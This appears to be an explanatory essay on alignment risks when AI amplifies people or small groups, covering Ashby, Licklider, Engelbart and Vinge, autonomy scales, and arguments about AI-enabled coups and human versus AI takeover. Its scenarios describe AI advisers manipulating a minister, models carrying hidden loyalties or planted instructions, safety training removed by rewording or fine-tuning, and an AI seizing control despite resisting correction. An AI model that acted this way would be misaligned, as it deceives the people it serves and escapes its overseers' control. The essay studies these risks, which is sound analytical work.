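# Alignment risks when AI amplifies people and small groups instead of acting alone

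## Intelligence amplification and the ways a human-AI team can go wrong

Intelligence amplification means using tools to extend what people can think through and do, rather than building a separate mind that acts for itself. A spreadsheet does this, and so does an AI system that helps a lawyer test an argument. Most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people they answer to intend, has focused on separate minds, particularly autonomous agents, which choose and carry out steps towards a goal without a person directing or approving those steps. A human-AI team instead consists of one or more people who set the aims and AI systems that advise them or carry out the work. Such a team can do serious harm even if the AI has no aims of its own, because the people may have bad aims. It can also go wrong when the people mean well, if the AI has come to shape their judgement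 or works for someone else.

### From Ashby to Vinge

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out the idea of intelligence amplification in 1956. He treated problem solving as selection, meaning picking the right answer from all the possible ones. He argued that people can amplify selection much as a crane amplifies force. His example was a water bath that needs a hundred temperature corrections a day, or 36,500 a year. Each correction is a choice between warmer and cooler, worth one bit. An owner who builds a thermostat using about 1,000 bits of design choices gets 36,500 bits of correct selection over a year, an amplification of roughly 36.

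In Ashby's account, the surroundings supply part of an amplified person's extra power, and so does whoever designed and made the machine, so the person depends on the amplifier's maker. By the same reasoning, Ashby reckoned that Hitler's own power to regulate Germany was that of one man, however total his control looked. If so, the rest had to come from other people, which is close to the later argument that a ruler's need for human cooperation limits what he can do.

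Four years later the American psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a division of labour in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. His evidence was a log of his own working hours, a sample he admitted was inadequate. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think, through work such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He also noticed that what he chose to attempt depended, to an embarrassing extent, on what was clerically feasible. If that is generally true, a tool that changes what is feasible will also change what its user sets out to do, so having people set the goals is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

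Licklider presented the partnership between people and computers as temporary. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected machines eventually to outdo the brain at most of what it does. He guessed that the partnership might last 10, 15 or 500 years before then. He also described systems in which the roles had already reversed, with human operators there mainly to perform the functions that engineers had failed to automate.

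The engineer Engelbart first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" because nobody was proposing to make people more intelligent. He adopted it in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) after deciding that the added intelligence belongs to the whole system of a person, the person's tools, language and working methods, and the training that ties them together. To show how much tools affect thought, he fastened a pencil to a brick, tried to write with it, and asked what sort of record-keeping, commerce and government could have developed around such an instrument. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defined augmentation partly as helping a person comprehend a complex situation, which a machine can fail to do even when it gives a finished answer.

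Experimenters now use some of these terms more narrowly. Augmentation is how much better a person performs with AI than a similar person does without it. Synergy is how much better a person and an AI perform together than the better of the two does alone, so a team can show a lot of augmentation and no synergy. Uplift is how much using AI increases someone's ability to do a task, often a dangerous one.

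*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) treats Licklider and Engelbart as founders of rival schools, with Licklider's school building colleagues and Engelbart's building tools, and traces the dispute to the present. The contrast is useful but overstated for Licklider, who gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Both men left the person in charge, and neither gave much attention to what someone with bad intentions might do with the added capability.

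In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he compared AI and intelligence amplification as two routes to it. Amplification looked easier to him because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He had hoped that it would also prove clearly safer, but reported that it had not. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans' evolutionary history makes them see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human one. He also remarked, when discussing software for running group work, that in politics such automation would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

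All of this was conjecture, and Vinge partly retracted some of it by noting that in the modern world losers often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. The elite he had in mind would be advantaged users, meaning people with earlier, larger or less restricted access to strong AI than others, or with power over how it behaves.

### From advice to autonomy

A finance minister could give an AI varying degrees of control. The AI might prepare forecasts and options while the minister decides and acts. The minister might instead set a goal, such as cutting the deficit by a tenth, and have the AI write the plan, draft the legislation and instruct the payment systems. At the highest degree of control, the AI would manage the treasury's cash and debt without any person choosing its steps.

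Engineers have drawn up scales of machine autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and adopts a newer scale for AI agents from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The newer scale grades an agent by the role left to its user. At level one, the user is an operator who directs everything. At level two, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and can take over at any moment. At level three, the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise. At level four, the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs approval. At level five, the user is an observer who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

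By late 2026, the systems in ordinary use cover most of this range. A chatbot that the minister asks about bond yields is at the advice end. Other systems work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, choosing most of their steps as they go. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, relies on a 2025 source when it says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true of a strict level five, where the user cannot step in, but it is out of date if it means that people still choose most of the steps.

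An arrangement can also move from one category to another. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. The same model with the same tools can consult its user before every action or before none, so changing a setting may change the category of the minister's adviser. A minister who signs forty transfers a day will stop reading them, and a nominally supervised arrangement then runs like an unsupervised one. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests: if an agent that fails to earn money on its own would succeed after one easy approval, it is about as risky as an agent that needs no approval. Their definition of a user includes other AI systems, so an adviser that hands work to five other agents counts as those agents' user, and the minister may never see what they ask it.

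Tong describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's proposal to measure automation and human control on two separate axes instead of a single range, since a modern camera automates a great deal and still leaves the photographer in control of the picture. The minister's case is harder because the minister, unlike the photographer, can't see at once whether the result is wrong.

### Three ways to lose a finance ministry

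A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system ought to act. If an AI advises a minister, the minister is its principal. But the minister also acts on behalf of parliament and the voters, so problems can arise either between the AI and the minister or between the minister and the people they represent. Team misalignment is conduct by a human-AI team that departs from what the people or institutions it answers to have authorised. A team can therefore be badly misaligned even when the AI does exactly what the minister asks, because the minister may ask for something that parliament or the voters have not authorised.

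"Principal capture" has no settled definition. Here it means that the person an AI should serve has lost real control, either because the AI steers that person's judgement or because it covertly serves someone else. The two call for different evidence. If an AI advises a minister, steering would show up as a drift in the minister's decisions after the AI is introduced, while covert service would show up as changes in the AI's advice when a particular outsider's interests are at stake.

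Suppose that the minister abolishes a tax on data centres, on the adviser's recommendation.

In one version, the minister owns shares in a data-centre company and told the AI adviser to find a respectable public reason, and it found a good one. The adviser did what the minister wanted, so there is no capture. An equally obedient adviser could help a minister starve opposition-run regions of money before an election by working out which payments to delay and drafting an excuse for each. That would be a step towards a power grab, which means taking power from others through illegitimate means.

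In another version, the minister has no shares and at first favours the tax, but over some weeks the adviser changes the minister's mind. This may be legitimate, since changing minds is part of an adviser's job. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) draws the usual distinction between persuasion, which openly appeals to a person's capacity to deliberate, and manipulation, which covertly undermines that person's decision-making, often through weaknesses the person is unaware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that the most effective manipulation leaves its targets not fully aware of how or why their judgement is changing. A manipulated minister may therefore sincerely report having thought the matter through.

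An AI can steer the people it advises without intending to. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that models trained on human writing may pick up the manipulative habits in it, and concedes that current frameworks cannot reliably distinguish helpful support from manipulation. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or argue for the side of its user, can also steer people by strengthening beliefs they only half hold. More speculatively, Vinge imagined a mind locked in a house whose keepers think a million times more slowly than it does, and supposed that it would talk its way out through "helpful advice". If he was right, confining an AI to an advisory role gives little protection against a sufficiently capable one.

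In the last version, the company that trained the adviser runs data centres. The model gives sound advice on pensions and customs duties but slants its advice where the company's money is involved. This disposition is a secret loyalty if it is undisclosed and someone deliberately put it into the model to advance a particular actor's interests. Milder forms are routine. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists advertisers, platform operators and model developers among those who shape an agent through default settings, contract terms or commercial incentives, without any intent to attack. It also lists outsiders who hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. The result for the minister is much the same whether the maker planted the instruction or a foreign lobbyist put it in a PDF, but the remedy is different.

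An outsider sees the same abolished tax in all these versions. Investigators would identify the corrupt minister from the minister's shareholdings and instructions. To identify the steered minister, they would need the record of the conversations, and probably a comparison with the minister's earlier decisions or other advisers' recommendations. A secret loyalty might leave no trace in the minister's files, so investigators would have to test the model on many cases or obtain its training records.

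### Compared with an autonomous agent

Now suppose instead that an autonomous agent runs the treasury's cash and debt, and pursues something that the treasury never wanted.

| | AI serves the minister's harmful aim | AI steers the minister | AI covertly serves its maker | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful aim | The minister | The model's training, or nobody's intention | People at the maker | The model's training, or a badly stated goal |
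| Who is accountable | The minister | The minister formally; the maker perhaps | Whoever put the loyalty in; the minister for relying on it | The developer and whoever deployed it |
| What limits the damage | The powers of the office, courts, officials who refuse | The same, plus rival advice | The same, unless rival advisers run on the same model | The agent's permissions, tools and computing power |
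| How to stop it | Remove or restrain the minister, or cut off access | Change the adviser and review past decisions | Replace the model with an unrelated one | Revoke permissions or switch it off |

The steered minister is the case most like the autonomous agent. In both, the problem starts in the model, and the main difference is that one acts through a person and the other through software. Work that makes models honest and keeps them from pursuing their own aims should help with both. It does much less about the corrupt minister, who would find a more obedient model more useful. Designers can train the model to refuse some requests, but whoever decides which ones gains some power over the ministry, and can abuse that position by giving the model a secret loyalty.

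Feng and colleagues cite the concern that responsibility becomes harder to trace as AI systems act more autonomously. When a minister makes a decision with an AI adviser, the minister's signature at least makes clear who answers to parliament, but it doesn't show whose judgement produced the decision. If Engelbart was right that the capability belongs to the whole system of person, tools and methods, there may be no clean way to divide the blame. If parliament dismisses a minister whom the adviser steered but keeps the adviser, it punishes someone without fixing the problem.

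An autonomous agent with hostile aims has to obtain access to money and authority, or misuse whatever access its operators gave it. An AI advising a minister starts with a person who already has legal authority. That gives the team more reach and makes its misconduct look like ordinary government for longer. But the minister knows they could lose an election or go to prison, which is a restraint an AI agent may not feel. How much this restrains the minister depends on whether they still need officials who could refuse to help or report what they saw.

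The comparison matters most in practice when deciding who should control the off-switch. Feng and colleagues give it to the user, which makes sense if the danger is an agent acting against its user's wishes. But the corrupt minister has no reason to press it, and the steered minister is not aware of any reason to. A minister whose adviser is secretly loyal to someone else would press it at once if told, but the maker may be the only one able to tell them. Giving the switch to parliament or a court would only partly protect against the corrupt minister, who would keep the same office and aim after the adviser was switched off and could look for another model.

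## Theoretical arguments that a small group with obedient AI could take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI could replace the soldiers, officials and staff whom people have always needed to seize or abuse power, and who can refuse to help. For example, a finance minister who wants to withhold money from opposition regions can have an AI adviser draft the plan in an afternoon, but still needs people to hold back the payments and everyone who notices to keep quiet. If AI did the work of all these people, a small group in command of it could do things that have so far required the consent, or at least the tolerance, of thousands.

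### What a ruler's helpers can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and others, argues that security forces restrain a government in two ways. If a government mistreats its police and soldiers, or the people they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. Large projects depend on cooperation too. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders of projects that size have to convince many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

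In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Davidson described two ways plotters get around these checks today. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove a government suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office gradually removes the checks on their power, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists, as happened in Venezuela. Mature democracies hardly ever suffer military coups, but Davidson thinks they are less well protected against executive coups.

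For military coups, he relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they call the senior officers together, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait for objections. A minority of the army can succeed this way even if most soldiers would prefer the old government, because no soldier knows what the others think.

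Plotters who win over the army may still be unable to keep power. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose plotters handed power back because discontent had spread through the society they needed to keep the country running. He thinks very powerful AI would change this, since a regime could use it to replace people who would not cooperate. AI could also help plotters by persuading everyone else that resistance is hopeless.

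### Loyalty and access

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to decisive capabilities.

Davidson illustrates open loyalty, which the report calls singular loyalty, with a story about the United States. Tension with China rises and the government hurries AI into the armed forces. The president argues that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, since weapons always have and no drone has ever checked whether an order was legal. Opponents object that this would make a coup easy, but lose the political fight. The president can then ignore court rulings, send machines to clear protests and dismiss officials who won't go along. He would probably use little violence, in order to look legitimate. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was plainly meant to divide control of the military,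 but he isn't confident that its text rules out a robot army that obeys the president.

The president in this story doesn't need a secret, a technical lead or a brilliant strategy. Hadshar similarly argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a leader could do this even if several equally capable companies supplied the government. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that armies adopt new technology very slowly. Hadshar found this more worrying than reassuring, because an army with little experience of vetting AI might go "slow, slow, slow, and then suddenly it's really fast" once competition or war forced it to adopt the technology.

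A secret loyalty suits people who lack the authority to demand obedience openly, most obviously the heads of an AI company. In Hadshar's version, a chief executive has the current AI put the loyalty into its successor, which passes it on to the next, until governments and armies are using systems that serve the executive. The executive might never have to order an open takeover, because the systems could ignore certain instructions and follow others. It takes experiments to find out whether anyone can build such a loyalty and keep it hidden.

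Exclusive access means one group has AI far better at strategy, persuasion or weapons design than anything its opponents can use. An AI company has this by default with any such model it builds but doesn't release, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in the company's work to get it. Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. The obvious way to use it is to ask the AI how to get loyal systems installed throughout the state. Without such systems, plotters would need something like hidden automated factories producing new weapons, which assumes far more capable AI.

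Open loyalty seems to be the strongest part of the argument, because it assumes the least. Alignment research also does less to prevent it than any other part. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Davidson that the technology behind a loyal robot army "is just alignment". Davidson partly disagreed, arguing that a president who wrongly believed his AI was aligned would still stage the coup, and would later lose the country to the AI. On this view, solving alignment mostly affects who rules after the coup. But he accepted that plotters would have reason to hold back if everyone knew that alignment was unsolved.

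### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that a plot fails if anyone refuses to take part, and that each helper independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If the plot needs 100 helpers, the chance that none refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does enough of the work that the plot needs only five helpers, the chance rises to 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. This is about 130 times as high, even though each helper is as likely to refuse as before.

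These results depend heavily on the assumption that helpers decide independently. Suppose instead that in four cases out of five the mood is favourable to the plot and each helper refuses with probability 1 per cent, while in the fifth the mood is hostile and each refuses with probability 21 per cent. The average probability of refusal is still 5 per cent, but the results are quite different.

| Chance that nobody refuses | 100 helpers | 5 helpers |
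|---|---|---|
| Refusals independent | 0.6% | 77% |
| Refusals partly correlated | 29% | 82% |
| All refuse or none do | 95% | 95% |

If the helpers' decisions to refuse are partly correlated, cutting their number from 100 to five raises the plot's chance of success by less than a factor of three. The number of helpers makes no difference if either all of them refuse or none do.

Real refusals are probably strongly correlated. If Singh is right, each soldier's choice depends on a guess about what the others will do. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), which fits a mathematical model of coups to data, likewise treats success as depending on whether citizens, officers and politicians can coordinate under uncertainty. The calculation that assumes independent refusals therefore exaggerates both how much protection a large number of helpers gives and how much of that protection AI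 would remove. But correlation also means that when refusal does spread, a whole army can stop obeying at once, a danger that a plot relying on machines does not face.

Davidson suggests that a coup might succeed with only 10 per cent of military AI systems secretly loyal to the plotters, provided that the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In this scenario, AI designed to stand back whenever the law is unclear would let the plotters win, even though a designer might well think that design cautious.

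The AI might also refuse. Suppose copies of a single model replace 95 of the 100 helpers and, because they share the same training, either all comply or all refuse. If the model refuses 90 per cent of the time, the plot's chance of success falls from 77 to about 8 per cent. The model would have to refuse about 99.2 per cent of the time to hold the plotters back as well as the 95 independent people did. Even that would not be enough if the plotters could rephrase the request and try again. A hundred attempts, each with an independent 0.8 per cent chance of success, would give them a better than even chance of getting help. Someone who turns down an invitation to a coup may also go to the police, but Hadshar worries that AI systems may have no good way to report what they have seen.

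On the other hand, a developer can train every copy of a model to refuse, which no one can do with an army of people. The developer can also remove the refusal later, or leave it out of the version its executives use. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much language models help users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on who is asking, so researchers can at least replace the invented refusal rates with observed ones.

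### From one government to most of the world

Plotters who succeed would control only one government. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile notes that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so a group that seizes power may still be a long way from controlling the future.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. They describe extreme concentration as having three components. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people believe. Second, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

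A small group could acquire power gradually, as a lead in AI builds on itself, or instantly, by hacking a system or seizing it by force. Control of hardware could also give a group power. Stead and Hobbs report that three companies control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. They use the argument about helpers to explain how a group could entrench its power. Heads of state have needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and company heads have needed boards and executives. Loyal AI could make that coalition unnecessary. Ordinary people could also lose their leverage over the state if it no longer needed their labour, taxes or military service.

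This definition is hard to meet. A company that earns enormous profits from AI has acquired power but may not have disempowered anyone. Existing dictatorships disempower many people, but rivals still overthrow them and their leaders still die. Even a permanent dictatorship in the United States would directly rule only about 4 per cent of the world's population. On the last point, Davidson argues that a dictator would be more likely than a democracy to dominate other countries. Competing American companies sell AI abroad fairly cheaply, and many American voters and interest groups would object to subjugating an ally. A dictator could order the companies to charge extortionate prices, and foreign buyers might have no other supplier.

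Hadshar also describes how power could become concentrated without a coup. Elections continue, but political parties increasingly use AI to choose their candidates, and the large technology companies that run the AI have biased it towards people who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the best handouts, and they are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. It would be hard to say exactly when democracy ended, and perhaps hard to find anyone who had broken the law. The term "principal capture", used for a single minister, also applies to the parties, since they believe they are choosing the candidates.

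Part of this account rests on a comparison with oil states. A government that lives on oil money depends little on its citizens, and many such governments treat their citizens badly. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Norway is a counterexample, and one explanation is that it already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money came. Hadshar offers another explanation, that oil provides perhaps 30 per cent of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. If the share of revenue explains the difference, strong institutions may not help once nearly all revenue comes from AI.

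These are rough figures for a handful of countries, and they can't separate the two explanations. Qureshi also pointed out that democracies let retired and unemployed people vote, and take some account of their interests, although these people produce little. Hadshar agreed that ideals matter as well as economic usefulness. She doubted that ideals would hold by themselves, because most of the world's people don't live in democracies and AI could very quickly change what people believe.

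### A company ahead of its rivals

Most of these scenarios allow for several suppliers of AI. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) considers what might happen if only one supplier matters. Cotra observes that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Only AI will be fast enough to patch the software flaws that AI finds, or to audit the frauds it makes possible. She calls this dependence extremely precarious even if the AI is not misaligned, and particularly so if AI progress suddenly accelerates. In June 2026 she judged that no company was far ahead, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for a couple of years.

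She expects this to change if AI takes over AI research and greatly speeds it up, which many researchers call an intelligence explosion. The same lead in months would then mean a much larger lead in capability. If, for example, some measure of capability doubled every year, a company three months ahead would have AI that was 19 per cent more capable. If it doubled every fortnight, the same lead would make the company's AI about 90 times as capable.

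At that point, the leading company's AI might be the only one good enough to defend anyone against that same AI. If the company sold it to the police and the army, both would depend entirely on one supplier. If that AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, Cotra thinks the government might as well be staffed by foreign double agents. If the company kept the AI to itself, it might be able to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

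Rivals would have AI too, so the outcome depends on what the leader can do before they reach its present level, which takes three months in the example. Cotra acknowledges that much depends on how fast AI takes off. Hadshar's profile adds that the acceleration might not last, or that abilities such as persuasion might soon reach a limit, in which case nobody would get far ahead. Deliberately keeping several companies level would help, but Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe. She would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with outsiders checking that they do both.

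Rivals' AI offers less protection against openly loyal AI. When Filan asked why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a president, Davidson replied that the government owns the robots and decides what software runs on them. An opposition party with an equally good model could get excellent advice from it, but the model would have no legal power to command anything.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further than the objection about rivals and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Its reasons are that AI crosses borders easily, that AI agents may break the law and undermine the regime in ways it can't punish, and that automation will leave many citizens redundant and angry. But this argument assumes that regimes cannot align AI with their values, while Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with obedient AI. If both kinds of system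 exist, a ruler might use the obedient ones for the army and the police. Angry citizens threaten the ruler only if they can still apply pressure, and Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting.

A state could also notice what a company was doing and stop it. Davidson could think of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. He said this was because the weapons needed soldiers, whom the military had trained, and because several manufacturers would have had to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles, but a company would face others. It would have to hide the AI's secret loyalty from its own staff and from outside testers, and destroy or lock away the training records and old copies of the model, since someone might invent a better test five years later. The loyalty would also have to carry over into hundreds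 of specialised military systems, while contractors and security services checked the designs for foreign tampering.

The plotters would have to trust their own AI as well. Filan suggested that a company able to give a model hidden loyalties ought to worry that the model had hidden aims of its own. Davidson thought careful internal testing might settle this for the company, but he agreed fear of misalignment would make some companies hesitate.

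All this makes a company coup look considerably harder than an executive one, which can happen openly. But governments' power over companies is reassuring only if someone can hold the government to account. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that a government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, giving the executive branch much control over what the models are trained to do. Nationalisation would stop a chief executive from taking over the state, but it would revive the problem of a leader with loyal AI. Stead and Hobbs call a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War "a warning shot" for such risks.

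### Why near-universal opposition might not be enough

Qureshi's main remaining doubt was that almost nobody wants a small group to take power. The losers would include voters, other AI companies and most of today's rich and powerful people, and it seems strange that they would all fail to protect themselves. Hadshar replied that events might move too fast for institutions to respond, or that people might not understand what was happening, particularly if those gaining power had the best tools for understanding it. Wars, unemployment and arguments about the rights of AI systems would compete for attention. It might also be hard to tell ordinary lobbying from the start of a permanent shift in power.

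She also worries that people might accept a bribe. If AI makes everyone who owns capital much richer, many who could resist may decide they will be fine.

These replies depend on different rates of AI progress. Plotters can rely on speed only if AI improves very fast, while bribery and confusion take time to work. Hadshar thinks a company could secretly build a robot army only after a large intelligence explosion, but a head of state could acquire a loyal army without one. The economic routes to power would probably come late, perhaps after a period in which manual workers gained bargaining power because machines could not yet replace them. People could use that time to strengthen their institutions.

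Singh's account of coups suggests another reason why opposition might fail, even without AI. Soldiers who all dislike a coup may still go along with it because each thinks the others support it. Even widespread opposition can therefore fail if opponents don't know how many others agree with them. People learn this through elections, a free press and public protest, which is why control of information would matter so much to a small group. It is far from clear that AI favours the small group here. Hadshar accepts that AI will also make checking facts easier, and that it "could all pan out fine".

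### How far reasoning alone can go

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish that a catastrophe will follow, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This is a fair test for scenarios like these. The story of the president's loyal army does fairly well because it includes a means of correction, soldiers refusing orders, and explains what would remove it. The story of the hollowed-out elections does worse because it relies on a decline in public understanding, which Hadshar's profile calls the least studied of the dynamics it describes.

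Arguments of this kind can show that a route to power is coherent and that no step in it requires an AI with aims of its own. They also identify the facts each route depends on, such as how often models refuse, how well a loyalty can stay hidden, how large the gaps between companies become, and how many people a ministry or an army still needs. But they can't establish those facts. Nobody has measured the 5 per cent in the calculation or how strongly refusals are correlated, and Davidson described his own estimate of the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States as "very made up".

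Claims that such a regime could be permanent have the least historical support. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany fell partly because they had rivals, and a single ruler of the whole world would have none. AI might also preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death, or enforce agreements between rulers indefinitely. No state has ever been run this way. Hadshar is "kind of sceptical" of claims that anything will last for ever, but she thinks such a regime would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years.

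## Arguments and expert estimates comparing AI-backed people with autonomous AI

The worry that a small group could use obedient AI to take power is newer than the worry that AI could take power for itself. Researchers disagree about which would be worse, which is more likely, and whether work to prevent one makes the other more likely.

### Which takeover would be worse

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues in his essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a takeover by people might well be the worse of the two. He first compares people and AI systems in general. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still profit from both when nobody is looking. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and they can monitor what a model does, and to some extent what it thinks, far more closely than any society monitors its members.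 He therefore expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

But most people would not seize control of the world if they could, and perhaps most AI systems would not either. We should therefore compare the people who would with the AI systems that would. An AI takeover would mean that the developers' alignment methods had failed, perhaps completely, while a person who took over would probably be self-obsessed and might have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others).

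Davidson raises the main objection to his own argument. Human values vary within fairly well-known limits, since most people like happiness, games and friendship. Nobody knows much about the values of future AI, so AI systems could have better values than people on average while the worst of them are much worse than the worst people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moral quality follows a bell curve. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and anyone who scores below −2 takes over. The AI systems that take over then average −3.6, which is worse than the −2.4 average of the people who do.

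He thinks this picture is partly wrong, because a takeover depends less on whether someone has bad values than on whether they respect the law, property and other people's freedom. For an AI, it depends more on whether the system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. A benevolent AI that was sure it could run things better might still take over. So a takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, but only moderate evidence that its values were bad.

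The same invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the share that takes over stays the same in each group, but disregard for limits determines who takes over, and this disregard correlates with bad values at 0.8 in people and 0.3 in AI.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the whole group | 0 | 1 |
| Share that takes over | 2% | 16% |
| Average score of those who take over, if bad values decide | −2.4 | −3.6 |
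| Average score of those who take over, if disregard for limits decides | −1.9 | −0.4 |

AI is now ahead, and it stays ahead unless its correlation rises above about 0.63. Much of the dispute depends on that correlation, which nobody has measured.

Several commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* in effect argued that an AI that took over would probably have bad values. One held that the difficulty of alignment determines both whether an AI takes over and how bad its values are if it does, so a failure to prevent takeover suggests a failure to give the AI good values. This commenter expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, which is harder to align than training on human approval. Another pointed out that systems trained this way often learn a goal other than the intended one. In one case, a system meant to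 identify tumours had learned to identify rulers. Researchers could describe that mistake, but the commenter doubted that they could describe the goals of more complex systems. Davidson expects the goals of AI to be recognisable because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AI will share.

He concedes much of the point about training. Future models may spend most of their training on automated tasks such as programming, which reward steady progress and efficient use of resources and have little to do with kindness. An AI with drives like these might use the future for something that people would find worthless. He suggests training an AI programmer inside a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers and sometimes gets feedback on how it treated them.

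The commenters disagreed most sharply about extinction. One argued that almost no competent person wants everybody dead, whereas an AI with some unrelated goal might kill everybody as a side effect. Another replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he had been able to replace anyone on Earth with whatever he preferred. The first commenter answered that most human desires involve other people, even if only to see them cower, and that survivors can eventually recover from a tyranny.

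Davidson draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same loss of practical constraints. Many tyrants are cruel because cruelty keeps them in power, and a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less reason to be cruel. He still worries about sadism and revenge, which seem more likely in people than in AI. One commenter thought extinction preferable to life under a ruler willing to inflict severe suffering. Davidson also expects that an AI capable of taking over would avoid the huge mistakes a human ruler might make, such as mishandling threats or dangerous technologies, although a human ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

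He leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad. His argument makes it hard to assume that a human takeover would be milder, but it doesn't settle which is worse, because extinction weighs so heavily in the comparison and the key correlation is unknown. One commenter noted that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare only the worlds where alignment just failed with those where it just succeeded. An AI whose alignment only just failed would probably keep some human values.

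### How alignment can help the wrong people

Someone who plans a coup with AI needs a system that reliably follows instructions over many steps. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) build on this to present a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. Misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, but if AGI is aligned, whoever controls it may do so instead.

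Alignment always means alignment with someone. If an AGI serves the aims of a company's board, everyone outside the board is at risk. In principle, an AGI that serves the aims of everyone whose interests count morally would avoid this problem. But the methods that align an AI with one group's aims can usually align it with another's, so the intended beneficiaries matter less than who can gain access to the system later.

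Developers most often align a model by having people or another AI rate its answers, then training it towards the higher-rated ones. They usually want it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to somebody with bad aims, while harmlessness makes it less useful to them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that harmlessness is fragile, because users find wordings that get round it and a small amount of further training can remove it cheaply. The developers of constitutional AI, the version in which an AI supplies the ratings, acknowledged that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

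Researchers can use representation engineering, which alters the patterns of activity inside a model, to make the model more honest or less inclined to seek power. Reversing the change makes it less honest or more power-seeking. Corrigibility has a similar weakness, because an AI that accepts correction from its rightful operators may also accept it from someone who has stolen it, or from a president who has stopped obeying the courts.

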